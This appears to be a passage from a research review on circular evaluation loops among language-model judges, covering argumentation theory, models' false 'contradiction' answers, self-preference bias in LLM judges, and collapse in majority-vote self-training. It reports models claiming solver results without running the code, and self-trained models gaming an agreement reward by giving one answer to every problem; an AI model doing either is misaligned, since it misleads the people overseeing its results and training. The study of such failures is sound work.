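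Dung also defined bolder options. A preferred extension is a set that contains no conflicts, defends all its members and cannot grow any further without losing one of those properties. The Nixon example has two, one for each view. A rough idea of what caution costs comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*. They generated 62,000 random frameworks of 6 to 25 arguments in order to train and test language models on computing the labels. The grounded extension contained 4.3 arguments on average, and a preferred extension 6.4. Random attacks may look nothing like real disagreements, so the ratio matters less than the fact that the difference can be large. (An ordinary program computes the grounded labels exactly, so a pipeline doesn't need a language model for this step.)

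### Conflicting evidence

Language-model systems have begun to use Dung's method to handle evidence. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) applies it to fact-checking. The system retrieves five or ten passages about a claim, and a model identifies the pairs that contradict each other. Another model, Jev, gives each passage a credibility score. In each contradictory pair, the more credible passage attacks the less credible one. The system computes the grounded extension, then prompts DeepSeek-V4-Flash for an answer, giving it all the passages, their scores and a list of the accepted ones.

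One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A news report's headline said it had, but the body text said the cause was a tear from vomiting. Jev scored the body text at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the body text's attack on the headline succeeded. DeepSeek answered yes when given only the passages, and correctly answered no when also given the scores and the list.

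Across whole datasets, the benefit was small. On CONFACT, a set of claims with conflicting sources, accuracy with ten passages rose from 78.2% to 80.3% when the model was given both the scores and the list of accepted passages. The scores alone gave 78.5%, and the list alone gave 76.7%, which is worse than giving neither. On the other two datasets, AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench, using the method on every question slightly lowered accuracy in most settings, with a drop of 3.4 points in the worst one.

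A likely reason is that the method often excluded no passages. With ten passages, the grounded extension accepted all of them for 73% of questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. When Han and colleagues used the method only where it excluded at least one passage, accuracy was higher than the plain system's in all six settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

The study provides little evidence about loops because its graphs cannot contain any. A passage can attack only one with a lower credibility score, so a chain of attacks can never return to its starting point. As a result, every passage is either accepted or rejected, and none stays undecided. The scores resolve the conflicts before Dung's method begins, so if Jev is wrong about which source to believe, the method will reproduce the error. Two contradictory passages with equal scores do not attack each other, so the system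 can accept both. If they did attack each other, both would stay undecided unless an attack from another passage settled the conflict.

Using credibility scores to give each conflict a direction is a sensible way to avoid loops if the scores have independent support. If the scores came from how often a source agreed with passages the system had accepted earlier, the loop would return in a part of the pipeline that the argument graph does not cover.

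### Should a pipeline accept the only solution?

Propagation settles none of the verdicts in the three-report loop, although only one assignment of verdicts fits. People disagree about whether to accept that assignment anyway. The argument for accepting it is deductive. Each report is either sound or unsound, and it is sound exactly when its claims are true. Only one assignment meets these conditions, so it must be the right one. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise, and the premise that only one assignment works can be verified by checking eight cases.

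The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which this way of reasoning seems natural. Put in terms of judges, P reports that at least one of Q's and R's reports is sound, Q reports that P's is sound, and R reports that P's is unsound. If P's report is sound, Q is right, and if it isn't, R is right. At least one of them is therefore right, which is all P reported, so P's and Q's reports are sound and R's is unsound. Propagation settles none of the three, because it doesn't assume that P's report is either sound or unsound while P is unknown. The encyclopedia suggests that this is a point against theories like Kripke's.

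The main objection is that nothing outside the loop supports the answer. Judges A, B and C could have written their reports without reading any of the work, and the solution would be the same. Having exactly one solution is also unremarkable. Suppose coin tosses decide what each of three verdicts should be for each of the eight combinations of values. Each combination then has a one-in-eight chance of satisfying all the rules, and the chance that exactly one does is 39%.

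The premise that every report is either sound or unsound is also doubtful. It fails when A vouches for B and B rejects A, because neither report can then be sound or unsound without contradiction. Applying the premise only to loops that have a solution can still give strange results. Suppose X's report says only that it is itself sound, and Y's report says that both reports are unsound. If X's report were unsound, Y's would be sound exactly if it was unsound, which is impossible. The only consistent assignment therefore makes X's report sound and Y's unsound. A pipeline that accepted this assignment would certify X because X vouched for itself and Y included its own report in its complaint.

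A stricter test based on Kripke's theory avoids this result. Fixed points other than the smallest give values to some ungrounded sentences and may leave others unknown. Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if it never conflicts with any other, and he says the largest intrinsic one "makes no arbitrary choices". The three-report loop has only two fixed points, one that leaves everything unknown and the solution, in which A and B are sound and C is unsound. They don't conflict, so the solution is intrinsic. The loop of X and Y has another fixed point, in which X's report is unsound and Y's is unknown. This conflicts with the supposed solution, so X gets no intrinsic value.

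The stricter test still relies on the reports alone, so the objection about outside support applies to it in full. Passing the test shows that the answer is not arbitrary, but not that there is evidence for it.

Baroni and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a loop has two solutions that agree on one point. Arguments A and B attack each other, both attack C, and C attacks D. If either A or B is accepted, C is rejected and D is accepted, but the grounded labels leave all four undecided. Accepting D requires assuming that A or B is right. If A and B are the opinions of two fallible judges, both may be wrong, in which case C may be right and D may have to be rejected.

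### What revision theory says

Gupta and Belnap's revision theory starts with a guess that gives every sentence a value, true or false, rather than with everything unknown. It then recalculates all the values at once from that guess, and repeats. A sentence is categorically true or false if it ends up with the same stable value whatever the initial guess. "This sentence is false" changes its value at every step. "This sentence is true" keeps whatever value the guess gave it, so it is stable but not categorical.

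For P, Q and R, revision agrees with the intuitive reasoning. If the starting guess is that all three reports are unsound, the first revision changes R's report to sound, the second changes P's to sound, and the third changes Q's to sound and R's back to unsound. After that, nothing changes. Every other starting guess leads to the same verdicts within three revisions.

Revision theory does not, however, settle the three-report loop, even though A, B and C have exactly one consistent assignment. If the initial guess is that all three reports are sound, the first revision leaves only A's sound, the second leaves only B's sound, and the third makes all three sound again. Seven of the eight possible guesses end up repeating this cycle. The eighth is the consistent assignment itself, which revision leaves unchanged but cannot reach from any other guess.

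| Loop with one consistent assignment | Propagation | Kripke's intrinsic values | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | settles nothing | P and Q sound, R unsound | P and Q sound, R unsound |
| A, B and C | settles nothing | A and B sound, C unsound | settles nothing |
| X and Y | settles nothing | settles nothing | settles nothing |

The split that separates P, Q and R from A, B and C also appears in other examples. Bae built 56 loops of four to six statements, each with exactly one consistent assignment. Propagation settled none of them. Repeated revision reached the solution from every initial guess in 15 loops, but failed from at least one guess in the other 41.

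Developers might well use a procedure like revision, running a set of judges repeatedly and giving each the others' latest verdicts until the results stop changing. Stable results are weak evidence because they can depend on the starting values, so a team has to try different ones before it can conclude anything. If two judges vouch for each other, their reports stay sound when both start out sound and stay unsound when both start out unsound. When one report starts out sound and the other unsound, the two swap values at every revision and never settle. The order of the updates can also matter. If A, B and C update one at a time in the order A, C, B, they reach the solution from any starting point, but in the order A, B, C they can cycle for ever.

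In 1975 Kripke found the smallest fixed point natural but did not firmly recommend it over the others. According to *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth* (Kremer and Rivello, 2023), he later endorsed a reading by Michael Kremer, who argues that singling out one fixed point as the correct one goes against the theory. That dispute is about what the word "true" means. A pipeline has the narrower purpose of reporting what the evidence supports. This gives it a reason, which a theory of meaning may lack, to keep to the smallest fixed point.

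The case for accepting the unique solution is strongest when its premises have independent support. In some logic puzzles about islanders, each islander always lies or always tells the truth by stipulation, so if only one solution is consistent, it must be correct. Nobody can guarantee this about language models, which are right on some questions and wrong on others. If a team did somehow know that each of its models was always right or always wrong, that knowledge would be evidence from outside the loop, introduced as a premise.

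Without such knowledge, the solution is more useful as a prediction. If the premises hold, C's report is unsound, which a team can check. If the team instead finds C's report sound, propagation would settle B's and A's reports as unsound. But the verdict in C's report is that B's is sound, so either the check was faulty or the rules did not describe the team's judges.

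## Can a model tell a solvable loop from a contradiction?

A team that doesn't want to work through eight cases by hand could describe the three-report loop to a language model and ask which reports are sound. Bae tested models on loops like this, each with exactly one consistent assignment, and the models often answered that the loop was contradictory. Bae calls this error a phantom paradox. In a pipeline, it could lead a team to throw out a set of reports that are consistent with each other.

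### The loops and their twins

Bae generated 144 circular systems, each with four to six statements about one another's truth. Each prompt contained a system, a question about one of its statements and four possible answers: true, false, underdetermined (true in some solutions and false in others) or inconsistent (the system has no solution). It also included definitions of all four answers and an instruction to consider every possible assignment of truth values. The main analysis covers the 56 systems with exactly one solution, for which "inconsistent" is always wrong.

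A model might fail on these systems because they are circular, because they are hard, or because the text is unusual. To separate these causes, Bae compared each loop with other versions of the same problem:

- A grounded twin has the same answer but no cycles, because some references give way to the values they have in the solution. In the three-report loop, replacing both of C's claims would turn C's report into "false and true". Propagation would then settle all three reports, as it did after the unit test.
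- A constraint twin states the same conditions as a list of requirements and never mentions truth. The rule that A's report is sound exactly when B's is becomes two requirements, "A or not B" and "B or not A".
- A matched control is a grounded version whose text is about as predictable to the model as the loop's text.

Bae fixed the hypothesis and main analysis before collecting answers from four open models. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered "inconsistent" and how often it answered correctly.

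| Model | Wrong "inconsistent": loops | Grounded twins | Constraint twins | Correct: loops | Grounded twins | Constraint twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

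On average, false contradictions were 31.0 percentage points more common on loops than on grounded twins, and 36.4 points more common on loops than on constraint twins. Accuracy on the loops was 32%, while always answering "true" would have scored 55%.

The gap between loops and grounded twins was 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for the larger Llama, but only 11.6 for both the smaller Llama and Qwen. The smaller Llama made the error even without a loop, calling 44% of the grounded twins inconsistent, and its gap could be due to chance. Qwen rarely made the error at all, although 18 of its 112 responses to loops contained no usable final answer.

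An answer of "inconsistent" from these models is poor evidence of a contradiction. They gave it for 64% of the systems with no solution, but also for 43% of those with at least one. Since three quarters of the 144 systems had a solution, only about a third of the "inconsistent" answers were correct.

### Why difficulty is not the explanation

The constraint twins were harder than the loops, with an accuracy of only 18%, yet they produced the fewest false reports of contradiction. The most common wrong answer was "underdetermined". Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why models report contradictions. Each constraint twin has exactly the same solution as its loop, so the difference must come from how the problem is presented.

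The word "true" does not seem to cause the gap. When Bae rewrote the loops and their grounded twins to describe registers that are on or off, the gap was 32.1 points, versus 29.9 with the original wording. In a smaller test of ordinary sentences that all referred to themselves, models called the ungrounded ones inconsistent 23.4 points more often than the grounded ones. That gap was 37.5 points for sentences whose only consistent value was false and 9.4 for those whose only consistent value was true, so some of it may come from sentences that sound contradictory but aren't.

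The gap with matched controls was 37.1 points, but this mostly repeats the first comparison on fewer systems, because the control was the grounded twin itself in 159 of the 171 matched cases. Unfamiliar text was an unlikely explanation anyway, since the loops were more predictable per word than the grounded twins for all four models.

The accuracy figures call for more caution than the false contradictions. In 21 of the 56 grounded twins, the statement in question referred only to fixed values, so the model could answer without looking at any other statement. The fall from 72% to 32% therefore partly reflects how easy some twins were.

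Bae's explanation is that models follow the references one at a time, much as propagation does, and treat failure to settle as a sign of contradiction. Some evidence supports this. Models answered "inconsistent" only slightly less often for the 15 loops that repeated revision always solves than for the other 41.

Evidence from inside the models is less helpful. Bae looked for a pattern of internal activity that separates true arithmetic statements from false ones, then used it to read the value of the statement in question before the model started answering. This worked for grounded twins that propagation settles in one round, but barely for those that need two to four. The gap in false contradictions was 31.0 points in both groups. The reading also failed on constraint twins, where false contradictions were rare. Failure to represent the answer in this form therefore does not by itself explain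 the error.

Individual answers were also unstable. Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, which changes the arithmetic inside the model very slightly, and only 175 final answers stayed the same. The average gap changed little, from 27.3 points to 30.5. The overall finding is therefore much more reliable than any one answer, but a team asking about its own loop would have only one to rely on.

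### Stronger models

The Gemma and Llama models date from 2024, and the largest of the four has 70 billion parameters. All the loops were short, artificial puzzles in English with one prompt format. Bae notes that closed models, or models trained to reason about such puzzles, may behave differently. No one appears to have published a test of the leading 2026 models on these systems, or on similar loops where "inconsistent" is a possible answer.

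The nearest evidence comes from the islander puzzles, usually called knights and knaves. Knights tell the truth and knaves lie, and the solver has to work out which speakers are which from their statements about each other. A speaker is a knight exactly when the speaker's statement is true, so the puzzles have the same structure as judges' reports on one another. In *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024), by Philipp Mondorf and Barbara Plank, language models often did no better than chance. Giving Llama 3 70B worked examples or asking it to reason step by step made little difference.

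Two years later, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same puzzle generator for a set of tests run repeatedly in August 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the puzzles, Claude Opus 5 91% and GPT-5.6 Sol 74%. In one sample puzzle, A says that B is a liar, B says that C is a liar, and C says that A and B both tell the truth. This puzzle has the same four arrows as the three-report loop, but it has exactly one solution, in which B is a knight and A and C are knaves.

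Strong models can usually solve small loops with one solution, but their exact scores are less reliable because there were only about ten puzzles and any text beyond the required format made an answer count as wrong. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite instructions, which might help explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero. More importantly, every puzzle had a solution, and the prompt asked for it. Models had no option to report a contradiction, so these results don't show whether stronger models still make Bae's error.

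On ordinary logical constraints, models tend to make the opposite error, classifying unsolvable problems as solvable. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) took unsolvable formulas and made each one solvable with a small edit. They counted a pair as correct only if the model classified both versions correctly. Most of the 12 models leaned towards classifying formulas as solvable. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, though about four fifths of the runs at the larger size timed out. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama 3 70B classified 80% of unsolvable formulas as solvable at the difficulty levels the study calls the frontier. The closely related Llama 3.3 70B classified about half of Bae's solvable loops as contradictory.

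A team therefore can't correct for a model's bias without knowing how the presentation of the loop will affect the model's answers. Rewriting the loop as constraints and asking the same model again doesn't help either. In Bae's experiment, this removed most of the false contradictions, but the share of unsolvable systems that the models correctly labeled "inconsistent" fell from 64% to 16%.

### Using an exact solver

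The constraints are more useful as input to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values meeting every constraint or proves that none exist. A typical solver picks a value, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, recording the failed combination to avoid repeating it.

Two runs of the solver are enough to classify any verdict in a loop. The team uses the first to check whether all the conditions can hold if the verdict is a pass, and the second to check whether they can hold if it is a fail.

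| Possible with a pass? | Possible with a fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | pass in every solution |
| no | yes | fail in every solution |
| yes | yes | the solutions disagree |
| no | no | the loop has no solution |

Bae's models had to choose between these four answers. For a loop of six verdicts, a short program could try all 64 assignments, but one of 50 verdicts has about a quadrillion, so larger loops need a solver. Loops are easier to check when every condition involves at most two verdicts. Zhang and colleagues explain that one can then draw a graph of which values imply which others and search it for strongly connected components. The loop has a solution unless some verdict's pass and fail values are in the same component.

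The solver only identifies the kind of loop. Even if the loop has exactly one solution, one can still object that nothing outside the loop supports that solution.

### Getting the translation right

If the pipeline's rules are already code, a script may be able to produce the conditions without a model. Knights-and-knaves puzzles are also easy to translate. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses one yes-or-no variable per character and requires a knight's statement to be true and a knave's to be false. Free-text judgments are harder to translate because a person or a model has to interpret them.

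*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists errors in translating into logic, including missing negations, reversed implications, and omitted or invented conditions. In a loop, a single error can change the number of solutions. For example, if a translator misses one rejection in a simple ring with two solutions, the solver will find none.

A less obvious mistake is to translate "A's report is sound exactly when B's is" as "if A's report is sound, B's is too", which drops half of the rule. Making this mistake in all three rules of the three-report loop gives the loop three solutions instead of one. If A vouches for B and B rejects A, the same mistake hides the contradiction and leaves two solutions. Even if the solver makes no errors, its answer about the judges would be wrong because it received the wrong conditions.

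*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that fail to run from those that run but encode the wrong problem. The second kind is more dangerous because nothing signals the mistake. Both kinds appear in *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning. About 25.5% of the solver programs that Claude wrote contained errors, mainly mismatched types, and Llama often failed to produce a program that would run. Some translations also added assumptions that were not in the text. In other cases, models presented a result as the solver's without running the code, and running it gave a different result. A pipeline should therefore run the solver itself instead of relying on a model's report of the result.

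Legal texts are probably harder to translate than a judge's statement that another report is unsound, so these error rates may not apply to such statements. Bae also suggests sending loops to a solver, but a program generated the constraint twins, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would translate a loop correctly.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks a model's translation against formulas that fixed rules derive from the sentence's grammatical structure, using a solver to test whether they are logically equivalent. For judges' reports, avoiding free text may be simpler. Each judge could fill in a form marking every other report as sound, unsound or not assessed, and a script could turn the forms into conditions. The form would need extra fields for claims that these marks cannot express, such as "at least one of these two reports is sound".

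## What happens when a model grades itself or is trained on its own grades?

The form could also ask each judge to mark its own report, but that mark would be as worthless as X's claim that its own report was sound. Most self-grading is based on more evidence. A model that grades its own essay can check the facts and arguments, as any other judge could, and it may well get the grade right.

A model that grades its own essay once does not create a loop, because the essay does not depend on the grade. Training the model on its own grades does create a loop, if a single node stands for all versions of the model, because the grades shape the answers that the model grades next.

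### When does a high self-grade show bias?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. A high self-grade alone doesn't show self-preference, because the output may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question, including their own. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons with a rival's, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. The weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet still ranked that answer higher than the other judges did.

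Bias is easier to separate from quality on tasks with an answer key. A model should prefer its own solution to a math problem when that solution is right and its rival's is wrong, so a better test of bias is how often it prefers its own solution when the reverse is true. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier findings that give reason for caution in treating self-preference as bias. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models favor their own work more, but that much of this preference reflects better work. Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. A judge that is only guessing will choose its own wrong solution about half the time, even if it has no preference for itself.

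Essays and medical advice rarely have an answer key, so researchers look for bias by comparing how different judges rate the same answer, giving a judge pairs of equally good answers, or estimating each model's quality and subtracting it from its results. The standard of quality usually comes from other models. If a judge rates its own answer higher than they do, it may be biased, or the answer may have a merit that the other models' ratings miss.

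### The same answer under different judges

Ansari and colleagues used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line. The judges saw the answers in random order without names, scored them on five criteria and ranked them. The main measure compares the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. The table also shows how much higher the model scored its own answer than the others did, on a scale of 0 to 5.

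| Judge | Places higher in its own ranking | Extra points in its own scores | Comparisons in which it preferred its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
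| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favored their own answers in the rankings, by 1.22 places on average. Ranks are a better measure of this bias than scores, because a harsh judge can give its own answers low scores and everyone else's even lower ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher.

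The figure of 1.22 slightly overstates how far judges moved their own answers up. In a list of eight, judges put their own answers in place 3.4 on average, while outside judges put the same answers in place 4.7. Part of that gap arises because an outside judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. Compared with the list's average place of 4.5, judges moved their own answers up by about 1.1 places on average.

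Self-preference persisted under several changes to the test. Without the five criteria, it averaged 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions, and the medical specialty made no clear difference. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, in 200 simulated consultations where each model played the doctor and a separate model played the patient. Longer answers generally ranked higher, but on the physicians' questions, models showed less self-preference when their answers were unusually long for them. The main limitation is that the blinded review by physicians is incomplete, so it is unknown whether a model's own ranking or the outside judges' is closer to a doctor's.

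Judges also favored the other model from their own company, but this comparison included the judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated family preference, the tendency to overrate related models, by not letting any judge grade its own output. The study used a larger and a smaller model from each of four open families. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, each pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgments.

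A good way to check the Qwen judge for bias is to compare its support for Qwen with the other judges' support for Qwen. Comparing its support for Qwen with its support for the other families is badly misleading, because Qwen wrote the best answers and a fair judge would also support Qwen more.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Own judge's support for its family, minus its support for the others |
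|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The last column mostly tracks how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95, which is why it makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. When the candidate stays the same and only the judge changes, Qwen and Yi show the same preference. The average preference is 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in a top ten from the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

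Awuni and colleagues also had people label 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote what. The two annotators they kept agreed on 266. Adding these human verdicts to the analysis did not shrink the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale. Human verdicts are stronger evidence than more model opinions would be, but annotators who disagree on a third of the pairs could miss small differences in quality.

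A likely reason for the preference is that judges favor text that is more predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability, on average, to words in answers from their own model family as to words in answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, but this is a correlation and doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the preference.

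Answer order had an even larger influence. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but may hide some real preference.

### Does the bias survive without a writing style?

If familiar wording is the cause, self-preference should disappear when every model uses the same words. Chae and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and had each model choose the 20 it found most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. Although the models wrote no text, a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

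The same ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made each one. Seven models rated their own selections higher on average than the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own selections 0.90 points lower than the rest.

After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to practically zero when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. An analysis of all ten judges that let the effect vary by judge found no significant average effect either. But it found large differences between judges, so an average near zero does not mean that each judge was fair.

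In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found such differences in ordinary text. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them out of ten. They counted two answers as equally good if their scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers twice, once in each order. The researchers compared how often a model chose its own answer both times with how often it chose a given answer from another model both times.

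LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for another model's answer, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and another model's in 42.2%. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three had a bias close to zero. One of the three, Llama 3.2 3B, chose a given answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, whether or not the answer was its own. Its choices evidently depended on the order of the answers, so its near-zero bias doesn't show that it judged fairly.

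The weak point of this design is that its standard of equal quality comes from two more models, GPT-5 and Gemini. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude's harsher judgment of those answers is correct. Yang, Hu and colleagues checked the standard against three human experts on deliberately difficult cases and found 79.8% agreement on which pairs were equal. That is respectable, but it leaves room for errors that favor particular models.

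These experiments agree more than their main findings suggest. The medical and family studies found a preference in every judge or family they tested, and both used ordinary text, where style could help a judge favor familiar answers. The story experiment removed differences in wording and found no preference on average. Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, because each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. Their argument is weaker than it looks because a habit of choosing certain story elements does not necessarily make their wording easier to predict, and the wording was the same for every judge. However, familiarity does not explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which presumably also finds its own writing familiar but chose against it.

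### Does it help to hide the author?

The studies' findings conflict more sharply on labels. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and the label was false half the time. Judges gave scores 0.43 points higher when the selection was labeled as their own. Who had actually made it had no significant effect. Six of the ten judges raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their supposed own selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labeled as another model's.

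A follow-up with research proposals found a smaller effect. Overall scores were 0.20 points higher on a ten-point scale when a proposal was labeled as the judge's own. Feasibility scores were 0.12 points lower, so the label does not make a judge more generous on every criterion.

By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues added each model's name to its answers, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names had not prevented the bias and may have made it a little worse.

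The difference between the two kinds of label could explain much of this. A judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" above an answer has to know that this is its own name, and the name may also carry a reputation. The phrase "your own selection" explicitly identifies the choice as the judge's. The judges in the story experiment also scored one selection at a time, whereas the medical judges saw all eight answers at once.

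Hiding authorship is therefore worthwhile when a pipeline would otherwise reveal to a judge that the work is its own, as when a model revises its own draft. It does little to reduce a preference for familiar writing, because the text stays the same. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which help only to the extent that the judges don't make the same mistakes.

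Another option is to change the question judges are asked, but the results are mixed. Yang, Hu and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But in the medical study, giving judges explicit criteria made almost no difference. One possible reason is that the medical judges could ignore their scores when they ranked the answers, while the five choices determined the outcome.

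### Training on the most common answer

A preference of one place in eight may be tolerable in a single ranking. Training is less forgiving, because a model that earns reward for what it already likes will produce more of it. The best-studied method of training on self-generated grades avoids asking the model for its opinion and counts its answers instead:

1. The model answers the same problem many times.
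2. The most common final answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct.
3. Every attempt that reached this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the process repeats with new problems.

Each attempt's verdict thus depends on the other attempts, and no answer key enters the process.

Voting helps when the model is right more often than not. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers, and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. A vote among 15 attempts will pick the correct answer 79% of the time, so the label is more reliable than a single attempt. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 21% of the time, and the label is less reliable.

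Repeated training pushes each of these cases further in the direction it started. *Co-RL* (2026) proves this for problems with two answers. Training is expected to move the model toward the correct answer if that answer's probability is above one half, and away from it if the probability is below one half. The starting point determines the outcome, as it does with two judges who vouch for each other. With more than two answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the attempts if the wrong attempts are spread across different answers.

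In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. At each step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. They trained it separately on three collections of math problems and tested it on competition problems not used in training. With each collection, the model's accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. With two of the three, this peak essentially matched the accuracy reached by training with the correct answers.

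The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as in training with the correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with the correct answers kept improving the model. Accuracy fell in the same way on one of the easier collections when training went through the problems more than twice.

### How agreement replaces accuracy

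During the collapse, the reward jumped while accuracy fell. Afterward, the model produced almost random text followed by the same final answer for nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal strategy under their rule, which rewards agreement among attempts, because if a model always gives the same answer, its attempts all agree.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers "0" to every math problem and receives full reward each time. Training runs in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) came close to this. A model answered 64 multiple-choice questions, and a vote among 16 attempts decided the reward. By the end, its most likely answer was the same letter on every question, and its accuracy was 12%.

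The usual way of calculating the reward makes a growing consensus hard to reverse. Many systems subtract the average reward for the same problem from each reward, then divide by the standard deviation. If 9 of 16 attempts agree, each of them receives an adjusted reward of 0.88, and each of the other seven receives −1.13. If 15 agree, each receives 0.26, and the remaining one receives −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that as agreement grows, the majority's adjusted reward approaches zero and the penalty for disagreeing keeps growing. If the only attempt that disagrees is also the only correct one, training penalizes the correct answer most heavily.

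This explains why a model settles on one answer to a given problem. It settles on the same answer to every problem because all problems share the model's parameters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that a change that affects all answers in the same way, such as a slight preference for one value or format, is rewarded on every problem, while what the model learns about a single problem is rewarded only on that problem. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared part of the model's output prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. Collapse was more severe with more training problems and with models that were less certain at the start.

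A small set of problems can therefore be safer than a large one. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 problems from a single competition, it settled on an answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. Once all attempts at a problem agree, they all receive the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from. With a steady supply of new problems, the model can still increase its reward by finding one answer that is rewarded on every problem.

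A model can train stably on a small set and still learn less from it than it could. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on the same competition. Agreement rose much faster under voting than under training with the correct answers, and accuracy leveled off soon after agreement reached its maximum. Voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training on the correct answers to the same problems raised it to 62.7%, although some of that gain was presumably memorization.

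The model's earlier training matters a great deal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested voting on several small models, and only those specialized in mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B gained for a while on science problems, then collapsed toward a single output. The experiments still used outside information, because the researchers had used the correct answers to filter out problems that were too easy or too hard for each model.

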